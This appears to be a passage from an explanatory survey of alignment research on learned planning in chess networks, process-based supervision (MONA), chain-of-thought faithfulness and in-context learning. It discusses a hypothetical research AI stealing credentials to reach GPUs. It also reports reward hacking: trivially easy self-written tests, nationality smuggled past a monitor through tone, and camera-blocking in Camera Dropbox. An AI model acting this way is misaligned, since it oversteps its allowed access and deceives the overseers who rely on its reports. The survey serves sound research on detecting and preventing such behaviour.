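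The finished player does compare predicted results, but only one move ahead, and the researchers wrote that comparison themselves. The comparison is an example of Christiano's outer loop. They also trained small networks to copy only Stockfish's best move, without comparing results. These solved 65.7% of puzzles, while small networks that predicted the value of every move solved 83.3%. Most of the difference came from the amount of training data, since a position has one best move but about 30 legal moves to evaluate.

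The player also had a weakness that is typical of stored values. When several moves were almost certain to win, the network gave them all the top score, even if one led to checkmate in three moves and another in five. Like the stored-distance route-finder, the player kept no plan from one move to the next, so it could switch between ways of winning without completing any of them, and sometimes it drew or lost. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in these positions.

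These results show how much of a planner's skill a network can store, but not what happens inside the network, which might look ahead within a single forward pass.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network from Leela Chess Zero looks ahead internally when run without the engine's tree search. The network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and it keeps a separate internal representation for each square of the board. Its developers trained it to imitate the results of searches guided by an earlier network. The training data recorded how much of the search went to each available move, but not the lines of play examined.

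The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions, then copied its activity for one square from the altered run into the original run. When they copied the tenth-layer activity for the square where the third move would land, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares not directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the largest effect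 in each puzzle averaged 0.55, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

The network also has a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing only this connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe could read the third move's destination from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

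The network had therefore learned part of the planner's method by copying the planner's conclusions, without being trained on the intermediate steps. But the researchers looked at only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. They also chose positions that were likely to require look-ahead.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that stored habits can override this look-ahead. They worked out which move the same network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the right move after an intermediate layer, but its final output was wrong. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. Most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network played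 a quiet move instead.

The researchers suspected that the network had a habit of playing safe, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. They altered its activity near the end of the forward pass so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129 with the same change. The habit also differed from the behaviour of the search used in training. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles with lost solutions, an average of 93.1% of it went to the correct move.

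This network learned both look-ahead and habits by imitation, and the habits sometimes determined its move. A researcher who found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

### A research system short of computing power

In their dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss how planning and habit might combine in a much more capable AI system. They imagine one that can complete a six-month machine-learning project, and agree that it must be able to set objectives, make plans and revise them when something fails. Partway through the project, it runs short of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. It could ask for more, or it could find some on a server and get access by stealing credentials or tricking an employee.

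MacDermott thinks the system might know how to break into the server but never consider doing it. If it learned by imitation, it may have acquired human research tactics and the skill of combining them in new ways, and taking over servers need not be one of those tactics. MacDermott meant that the option would not occur to the system, not that the system would have a rule against certain strategies, as Gillen at first thought. MacDermott also thinks AI systems become more capable largely by storing more useful computation. For example, a chess program with better stored evaluations plays better even if it searches no more than before.

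Gillen replies that research constantly involves noticing that something is missing and finding a way to get it. A capable research system must have practised this in thousands of different situations, and a shortage of GPUs is another such situation. Gillen estimates that any truly novel six-month project would include more than ten steps that are further from the training data than the plan to obtain GPUs.

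MacDermott could not refute this estimate, but later argued that how easy a task is for a system depends on how the system stores knowledge. Some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. A system may therefore be able to use knowledge for one purpose but not for another. Gillen accepts that facts can be hard to retrieve in this way, but thinks the procedures for seeking missing information are more general.

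They also disagree about how long a limit instilled by training would last. MacDermott thinks that training the system to favour one scientist's style of research would probably change which ideas it considers but not its goal, so it might overlook effective strategies indefinitely. Gillen expects that after months of work, the system would notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and would try to correct this. Gillen accepts that training can create such habits, but thinks the drive to solve the problem would often override them.

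So they agree that planning can be built out of stored pieces. Gillen expects a real system to be a "hacky mess" and counts it as a planner if it can overcome many kinds of new obstacle. They disagree about whether a system that is good enough at research would also make plans that use means outside research.

An experimenter could test this by training a system on research tasks that never involve acquiring computing power, then leaving it short of GPUs in a simulation with a poorly protected server. If the system broke into the server only after someone mentioned it, that would suggest it had not considered the option before. If it left the server alone even after the mention, a rule or preference against breaking in would better explain its behaviour.

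Leela partly supports both sides. Its habit of safe play overrides solutions the network has already found, much as MacDermott would expect. But Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine recovers these solutions if it searches for long enough, although the habit increases the computation needed. This is closer to Gillen's prediction about a system that works on a problem for months. The comparison is limited because Leela's programmers wrote the search and gave it a fixed objective, while a research system built from a language model might have to learn both.

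## Does process feedback keep a model from pursuing outcomes?

Suppose the developers of the research system that ran short of GPUs reward it for finished research. If it once breaks into a server by guessing a password and nobody notices, the project goes better, the reward rises, and training strengthens whatever led to the break-in. If graders instead judge each step on its own before it happens, the break-in earns no reward for the results it makes possible. The safety argument for process feedback is that if the real consequences of an action never affect the training signal, training never strengthens a tendency to bring them about.

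### Limiting hidden computation or blocking the signal

Ought wanted to limit how much computation happens between the steps that people inspect, and how much unreadable information passes from one step to the next. On this view, the greatest danger comes from models that can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to a whole branch of science that people can't follow. A model with little hidden computation and memory has less room to hide such knowledge.

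Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) describes a version of process feedback that allows the hidden computation. A system proposes a plan and is rewarded according to whether the plan makes sense to people, regardless of how well it works. Karnofsky later set out the procedure in an exchange with Steven Byrnes. The system carries out most steps with no weight updates. At random moments, auditors have it generate several alternative next steps. They rate how good each one seems, without knowing how it would turn out, and use the ratings to update the weights. Karnofsky claims only that developers might avoid unintended behaviour if training doesn't specifically reward it.

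Byrnes pointed out that a system could hack into a website while it is thinking, read a textbook it should have paid for, and use it to propose a better step. The auditors would see only the proposal, so by rewarding it they would also reward the hacking. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes therefore isolates the system from the internet and from people while it thinks. It may brainstorm for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose an email, because the training signal reaches back only to the end of the previous step. Karnofsky thought it would be enough to restrict what the system can do while it generates the alternatives for an audit.

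### How MONA replaces later rewards with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest average value of

*rᵢ* + *γrᵢ₊₁* + *γ*²*rᵢ₊₂* + …

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for the current step, the other terms are the rewards for later steps, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. An early action therefore earns credit for everything it makes possible, including an exploit several steps later. MONA removes the later rewards and favours the action with the highest value of

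*rᵢ* + *Aᵢ*

*Aᵢ* is the approval of an overseer (a person or another model), who estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. The optimisation is short-sighted because it leaves out later rewards, so any foresight that training adds comes from the overseer.

In the small town from the route-finding example, suppose a driving program loses one point for every minute it drives, and there is a one-minute shortcut from B to T across a public park, where cars are forbidden. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns to go to B and cross the park, because that route takes 3 + 1 = 4 minutes and the route over the bridge takes 2 + 3 = 5. Under MONA, the overseer predicts the time remaining from each junction, and an overseer who has never thought of the park predicts 5 minutes from B. The comparison at S is then 2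 + 3 = 5 minutes through A against 3 + 5 = 8 through B, so the program learns to go to A. This is the same calculation as the stored-distance program's, with the overseer's predictions in place of the stored times.

The overseer has prevented the exploit without knowing it exists. But if the shortcut were a new public road, the same overseer would prevent the program from learning a better route. A program that started at B would still learn to cross the park, because the time saved is part of the reward for that step. To prevent this, the overseer has to notice that the step crosses the park and disapprove of it.

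Farquhar and colleagues call the journey from S through the park *multi-step* reward hacking, because it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Crossing the park from B is *single-step* reward hacking, which MONA does not address. They also prove that an agent under MONA's objective can gain by influencing the current state, reward and approval, but not by influencing any later state or reward. The agent therefore still has an incentive to impress the overseer.

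MONA doesn't discourage planning within a step, and a step can be long. In the coding experiment below, each step was a reply of up to 4,096 tokens.

### Three experiments

Two of the experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA scored the models in the same way, and differed only in whether the score for the second step also affected what the model learned about the first.

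In the coding task, the model read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivially easy tests and poor programs that passed them. The MONA-trained models had lower measured scores but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back. These models also tried easy tests during training, but their reward for writing tests did not include the later benefit of having easier tests to pass. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

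In the loan task, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data was constructed so that cash flow gave the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor almost never penalised them. They had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the application described a Welsh woman, the model presented these figures favourably. When only "Welsh" was changed to "English", the model wrote that her expenses left "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the scores of models trained by ordinary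 reinforcement learning. It did not affect the MONA-trained models, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, had more steps. An agent in a small grid earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can exploit this by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Agents that optimised over enough future steps learned the exploit, but MONA agents did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for neural networks from the original team's published data. The network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning used the exploit 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA network used the exploit 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Its overseer's approval was calculated from the intended behaviour, so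 this tested MONA with a nearly ideal overseer.

In the loan task, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the setup even though a monitor scored the first step separately. Scoring steps separately is therefore not enough to prevent such exploitation if earlier steps still get credit for later rewards, as they do in the process version of GRPO.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

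Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with a different kind of approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to signal nationality, this time to the frozen copy. This also rules out outcome-based step labels, such as Math-Shepherd's, as a way to keep a model from pursuing outcomes.

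They rank possible sources of approval roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis of the overseer's approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task | The model learns only steps that would help the overseer |
| How useful the action looks if the model continues | The overseer may misjudge a single step |
| A forecast from a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | The forecasters may foresee a successful exploit and rate it highly |
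| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The model may steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The result when the model finishes the task in a simulation | The model can learn any exploit that works in the simulation |
| The result when the model finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers built the approval in their main language-model experiments in the second way.

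Heath began to test less ideal overseers in Camera Dropbox. One classifier learned to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another whether it belonged to the exploit, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the failures to too little training. Because the agent rarely completed the task, the result is weak evidence that a competent agent would avoid the exploit.

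### What Byrnes grants and disputes

Byrnes at first found the name "process-based" misleading, because each step the model writes out is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody sees, and that thinking might include a plan to escape. Karnofsky replied that the benefit comes from not rewarding dangerous behaviour and does not depend on seeing the thinking. This answers the objection for Karnofsky's version and for MONA, but not for methods that rely on understanding the model's reasoning.

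Byrnes then separates two ways for a system to become dangerous. In the first, it gains a little power by accident, scores better because of it, and learns to seek power more boldly. In the second, it has never sought power before, but it plans towards a long-term goal of its own and tries to gain power when it sees an opportunity. Byrnes grants that process-based supervision solves the first problem.

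Another worry is that training on audits rewards proposals that look better than they are, and that over time the model's explanations could turn into manipulation and outright falsehood. Karnofsky argues that overselling a proposal is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI takeover, and Byrnes tentatively agrees.

Their main disagreement is about the second problem. A system that thinks for a long time before each audit does better if it sets subgoals, invents strategies and works out how the auditor will react. It also does better if it predicts the future, because a competent auditor's opinion of a step depends partly on the step's actual consequences. Byrnes therefore expects a sufficiently capable system to develop some preferences about later events, because these would usually lead it to choose steps the auditor approves of.

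Byrnes concedes that training would correct a system that gave up approval now for a better result later. But training has nothing to correct while the same step earns approval and leads to the better result. In the small town, a program that wants to arrive early and one that wants approval both take the bridge if the only alternative is the 8-minute route. They would choose differently only if there were a shortcut the overseer didn't know about, and if the program first discovers it after training, it is too late for training to correct the choice. The same ambiguity arises in CoinRun between pursuing the coin and pursuing the end of the level. Byrnes offers no experiment showing that approval training produces preferences for outcomes such as arriving early.

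Karnofsky considers this problem noticeably less likely than one caused by directly rewarding unintended outcomes. Byrnes accepts that this may be right, but wants a strong reason to expect safety, and doesn't think being better than outcome rewards is one. Byrnes also warns that these arguments assume a future system that learns more like a human brain, and may not apply to language models.

### The cost in ability

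Byrnes feels more strongly that the method would make advanced systems much less useful. He compares a system trained this way to an employee who believes that the world will end whenever they press Send, and that their boss will then judge the email. The employee cares about the email's effects only to the extent that the boss predicted them.

Such an employee would do badly when the boss knows less about the project than they do. Byrnes imagines a system designing an aeroplane that proposes asking a bolt supplier about the temperature used to treat its steel. The auditor would have to pick out this one useful proposal from perhaps thousands that look similar. Attempts to learn are also hard to judge. If the system asks to buy a $225 laser-safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, the auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. An auditor who can't see why a step is good won't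 reward it. Farquhar and colleagues themselves say MONA would have great difficulty producing a move like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players and later proved brilliant.

Still, a MONA-trained system can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward the overseer would earn by finishing the task, a perfectly trained system earns at least as much as the overseer. This is because it picks the best option at every step, while the overseer may not. In Camera Dropbox, even very noisy approval could produce good behaviour without the exploit if the agent optimised over a suitable number of steps instead of one. But the theorem assumes that the overseer's estimates are accurate, and in Byrnes's examples they would not be.

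The experiments do not establish how much useful performance is lost under MONA. In the loan and coding tasks, the extra reward lost under MONA came from exploits, so losing it was an improvement. Measuring the loss of useful performance would require tasks with good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues expect such a loss and advise against using MONA for current systems, whose exploits developers can usually detect and fix. They propose it for systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

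### Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

MONA's overseer can judge an action without trusting the reasoning behind it. Many other forms of process feedback score the chain of thought, so they rely on it being *faithful*, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this as information travelling from the prompt to the answer through the written reasoning. The reasoning should be enough to determine the answer, and changing it should change the answer. If the answer comes directly from the prompt, the reasoning may be a justification added afterwards.

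One common test puts a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this research and reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. A grader reading such a response would score reasoning that leaves out a cause of the answer. The paper also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

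Other results are more encouraging. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it, as with a calculation too long for one forward pass. Models trained to reason at length may also be more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without such training, but it used only one kind of hint on one multiple-choice exam.

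A model's text can also mislead the reader even when the model depends on it. In the loan experiment, the decision depended entirely on the summary, so the information about nationality did pass through the text. The monitor missed it because it was conveyed through tone. The monitor's penalty was not the reason for the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed it only indirectly. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. Under process feedback, a grader can therefore approve steps that look sound while the model uses information the grader would reject, and the model may keep hiding that information even when the pressure to hide it is removed.

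### Is the trained model tool-like?

MONA's theorem is about the training objective, which does not reward setting up a later success. It does not establish that the finished model is tool-like. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model may pursue exploits that its reinforcement learning did not encourage, for instance because developers have given it a certain character. This is a practical concern under the persona account of language models, because a model could learn in pre-training to play a scheming character and keep that ability through any number of audits.

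Approval can also reward reasoning about outcomes. The overseer approves of actions that seem likely to help, so on an unfamiliar problem a model may have to predict consequences to find an action the overseer will like. A model that does this could be aiming only at approval for the current step, or it could be aiming at the result. A model could also produce sensible-looking steps out of stored habit. MONA's experiments measured whether models learned particular exploits, and all three kinds of model could have avoided them.

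Researchers could test whether a model trained with MONA pursues outcomes by telling it, before it writes the tests in the coding task, that easy tests would raise its final score. The instructions would still ask for thorough tests. If the model switched to easy tests, it would be pursuing the later score, although training never rewarded it for doing so. If it kept writing thorough tests, and also passed up different exploits in other tasks, that would be evidence that the model itself is tool-like. Until researchers have such evidence, "tool-like" describes the incentive in MONA's training better than it describes the model.

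## Do transformers run an optimisation algorithm on what is in the prompt?

Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, but the model can still learn from its prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, it can often apply the rule to a new case. The lever-pulling network in Branwen's example did something similar when it changed levers after a few low rewards.

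One explanation is that training builds a learning algorithm into the network, and each forward pass uses it to fit a small model to the examples in the prompt. The network would then be a mesa-optimiser, because it would run an optimisation process of its own.

### One step of gradient descent as attention

Transformers represent each token as a list of numbers and move information between tokens through *attention*. An attention layer computes three more lists from each token's list, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by the key of each token available to it, which gives each of those tokens a score. It then adds up their values, weighted by these scores. A standard transformer first uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, while *linear* attention uses the raw scores.

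Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains *N* examples (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), and the task is to predict *y* for a new input *x*_q using a rule of the form *y* = *wx*. The squared error on the examples is

*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

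One step of gradient descent with step size *η* changes *w* by

Δ*w* = −(*η*/*N*) Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)*xᵢ*

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.4, the starting rule predicts 0 for both examples, so its errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input gives −2 and −8, which average −5. The step therefore raises the weight by 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the prediction for a query of 3 becomes 6.

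Attention can produce the same number without storing the weight anywhere. Because *w* starts at 0, the new prediction is

Δ*w* × *x*_q = (*η*/*N*) Σ *yᵢ* × (*xᵢ* × *x*_q)

This is an attention sum in which each example's input is the key, its label is the value, and the new input is the query:

| Example | Key × query | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 | 24 |

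The products add up to 30, and multiplying by *η*/*N* = 0.4/2 = 0.2 gives 6. Von Oswald and colleagues' version uses the error as the value, instead of the label, so the layer outputs −6 and a final multiplication by −1 gives 6. Using the error allows a nonzero starting weight.

The same layer also subtracts from each example's label the part that the new weight explains, which in this case leaves nothing over. With a step size of 0.2, the weight would reach only 1, the prediction would be 3, and the leftover labels would be 1 and 2. A second layer working on these leftovers would add 0.5 to the weight and move the prediction to 4.5. A stack of layers can therefore take several steps towards the right answer.

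A single step has a weakness, because training fixes the step size in advance. The examples (2, 4) and (4, 8) follow the same rule as before, but one step of size 0.4 gives a weight of 8 and a prediction of 24.

### What small transformers learn

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random linear problems, each with ten examples and a newly drawn rule. They trained the layer only to reduce the error in its final prediction, not to copy an optimiser's steps.

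The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple correction for scale, its weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer that averaged the two sets of weights performed just as well. On larger inputs than those used in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way, much as in the example with doubled inputs. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that a single linear attention layer cannot do better than one gradient step on this type of problem.

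Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step described these networks well. The transformation lets one step size work both for directions in which the inputs vary a lot and for those in which they vary little. Networks with extra layers that first transformed the inputs could also fit curves such as sine waves, by applying the linear method to the result.

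The researchers trained the networks in these experiments specifically to learn from sets of examples. Language models learn to predict the next token, so a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. The sequence 1, 2, 4, for instance, contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a network that fits a weight of 2 to these pairs will predict 8 next. Each item in the paper's sequences was a list of numbers, and each sequence followed its own rule.

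Networks with one linear attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. The researchers also trained standard seven-layer transformers with softmax. The first layer learned to copy each item into the next token, so that each token held a pair of consecutive items. In later layers, the next item became easier to read from the network's activity as depth and context increased. As the context grew, the transformers' errors also fell almost exactly as the errors from seven steps of another algorithm did. The researchers had derived that algorithm mathematically and tuned it to predict well, not to resemble the transformers. The match in errors is weaker evidence than the matching weights in the one-layer case, because different algorithms can make errors of the same size.

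The copying step also explains why these networks' predictions got slightly worse before they improved when the researchers gave them examples of a linear rule. Large language models show the same pattern. If the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6) appear in a row, the first layer pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 6, but it also pairs 2 with 3, which links an answer to the next question.

### Fitting a rule or retrieving a similar case

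A transformer could also learn from examples without fitting a function to them. Von Oswald and colleagues compare their account with *induction heads*, attention circuits that find earlier inputs similar to the current one and predict what followed them. Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so this method can only average the labels in the prompt. It could not output 6 in the first example, where the labels are 2 and 4.

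Another possibility is least squares, which solves for the best weight exactly instead of taking a step towards it. For a rule of the form *y* = *wx*, the best weight is Σ*xᵢyᵢ* / Σ*xᵢ*². The three methods make different predictions for a query of 3:

| Method | Examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) | Examples (2, 4) and (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 0.4 | 6 | 24 |
| Least squares | 6 | 6 |
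| Averaging the labels of similar inputs | Between 2 and 4 | Between 4 and 8 |

On the artificial sequences, retrieval became less accurate as the items grew longer, while the accuracy of least squares hardly changed. Von Oswald and colleagues could also replace any softmax layer after the first with a linear one with little loss in performance, if the items were long enough. This result favours fitting over retrieval, because retrieval depends on softmax to pick out the closest match.

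In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one linear attention layer that learns to predict sequences in which a fixed rule turns each item into the next. They assumed a particular pattern in the layer's initial weights and proved that training converges to exactly one step of gradient descent if the numbers in the first item are independent of one another, average zero and meet a mild technical condition. They also proved that without such a condition on the first item, training generally converges to something else.

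Even when training reaches the gradient step, the layer may predict badly. Zheng and colleagues proved that it cannot recover the true rule when the first item comes from a standard normal distribution. The example with doubled inputs suggests that the layer fails because the numbers vary in size from one sequence to the next, and no single step size suits them all.

### Optimising a prediction is not optimising an outcome

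Fitting a function to examples is optimisation, but of a prediction rather than an outcome in the world. If the labels in the first example change from 2 and 4 to 3 and 6, the layer's prediction changes from 6 to 9. With the original labels, the layer will still output 6 even if the user plans to discard any answer above 5, because its calculation uses only the examples and the query and doesn't represent what the answer will lead to.

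It is also debatable whether one gradient step makes the layer an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires a search through possible outputs or plans. The layer computes one weighted sum without evaluating alternatives. A deep network that repeatedly reduces the remaining error comes closer to meeting this definition.

A system that optimises outcomes could still use fitted predictions. If the inputs were actions and the labels their results, another part of the network could choose an action based on the predictions. The experiments on linear rules did not test for such a part, because the networks had no actions to choose between.

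### Do language models use gradient descent on their prompts?

Results about small networks and linear rules may not hold for language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that researchers had conflated the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent with the claim that ordinary pre-training on text produces such weights.

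Shen and colleagues compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In a model of that size, the construction would make over 99.99% of the numbers in the key and query matrices zero, but LLaMA-7B's matrices had far fewer near-zero values. Another model, GPT-J, stayed about as good at in-context learning during a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing. If GPT-J was using gradient descent to learn in context, many different sets of weights must be able to implement gradient descent.

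Shen and colleagues' main argument is that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, whereas a gradient step is not. A gradient step averages over all the examples, so order makes no difference. In the worked example, 6 + 24 and 24 + 6 both equal 30. When the researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. They varied more than when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the examples using versions of gradient descent in which order can matter.

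Fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions differently from putting the same examples in the prompt, and it usually worked less well. On the news task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy. It took 512 examples to reach 69%, comparable to in-context learning with far fewer.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis, in which the gradient step adjusts a small model that exists only in the network's activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this adjustment by fine-tuning one part of a single layer, but they could not check every part of LLaMA that might contain such a model. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

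An earlier study by Dai and colleagues reported direct support for the fine-tuning claim in real language models, finding that examples in a prompt change a model's internal activity in much the same direction as fine-tuning on them does. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with an untrained network, which cannot learn in context. One measure compared changes in the attention layers' outputs, and the untrained network scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets. A second measure compared where the layers directed their attention, and the trained network scored higher on three of the five. The similarity scores were mostly low, so neither measure gives the claim much support.

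Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that each layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in ordinary gradient descent the change to a layer also depends on later layers. A version of gradient descent without this dependence resembled in-context learning more closely, raising the average score on the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match.

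*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the theory. It argues that transformers with softmax may learn to classify examples through *kernel* gradient descent, which replaces the product *xᵢ* × *x*_q with a more flexible measure of similarity. We still don't know whether large language models use such a method on ordinary text.

### Larger models and more varied tasks

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave language models prompts containing examples with flipped labels, such as favourable film reviews marked "negative". Large models tended to follow the flipped labels, while small ones kept answering according to the words' usual meaning. A cached association between praise and the word "positive" would explain the small models' answers. The large models could override that association, but this does not require gradient descent, since a model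 could detect that the labels are reversed and swap them.

The algorithm may also depend on the transformer's size. According to Shen and colleagues' review, Akyürek and colleagues found that small transformers trained on linear problems behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved like least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues think the larger ones still use gradient descent but also transform the data. In the example with doubled inputs, a small transformer would answer 24, and a larger one would answer 6 or something close to it.

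The number of different training tasks also matters. Kirsch and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found that transformers trained on few tasks memorised them. With enough tasks and a large enough network, they learned a method that also worked on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues (2023) found a similar shift with linear rules. A transformer trained on too few rules treated each new problem as though it followed one of those rules, but past a certain number it could fit new ones.

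This fits Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, in which a greater variety of situations favours learned search over stored answers. But the networks in these experiments learned to fit a rule to data, so the results do not show that variety in training also leads networks to learn a procedure for choosing actions.

### When training favours memory over the prompt

A model's training data can also favour stored answers over learning from the prompt, even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares models to water fleas, which grow a protective helmet only if they detect chemicals from a predator. This flexibility is useful if predators come and go and the chemicals are a reliable sign of them. If predators were always present, a flea might as well always grow the helmet.

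The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on two tasks. In one, each of 1,623 handwritten characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and asked for the label of a third image, which showed one of those two characters again. The network could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. In the other task, the network had to predict a point on a sine wave from ten other points.

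Ku and colleagues varied how quickly the correct answers changed during training and how often the prompt was accurate. To find out which source a network relied on, they gave it prompts that contradicted its current training task. If *E*_prompt is its error measured against the answer implied by the prompt, and *E*_weights its error against the answer stored from training, its preference for the prompt is

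*E*_weights / (*E*_prompt + *E*_weights)

A score near 1 means that the network follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means that it follows its stored answer.

Networks mostly used the prompt when answers changed often and the prompt was reliable, and mostly used their weights when answers stayed the same, which made stored answers sufficient.

In one exception to this pattern, the networks in the character task kept copying labels from the prompt when the prompt was always right, even if the labels never changed. Memorising labels for 1,623 characters takes a lot of training, while copying a label from the prompt is easy to learn and already worked well enough.

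In-context learning can also fade with more training, as transformers that learned to use the prompt come to rely on their weights (Singh and colleagues, 2023, cited by Ku and colleagues). Ku and colleagues saw this in the character task when the labels never changed. In the sine-wave task with moderately stable answers, the networks instead relied on a stored approximation first and only later learned to use the points in the prompt.

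The researchers attribute the order to how difficult each method is to learn. They measured difficulty by summing a network's errors over the whole of training in conditions that strongly favoured one method. Using the prompt had the lower total for characters, and using the weights had the lower total for sine waves. In each task, the networks started with the easier method. To test the explanation, the researchers reduced the number of characters to 100, which made the labels much easier to memorise. The networks then recalled labels first and switched to the prompt later.

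These findings make it harder to predict how a language model's reliance on its prompt will change with further training. Depending on the data, more training can replace a flexible method with stored answers or do the reverse. In the character task, the flexible method is only copying, so a network can be good at learning from its prompt without optimising anything.

### Learning from rewards in the prompt

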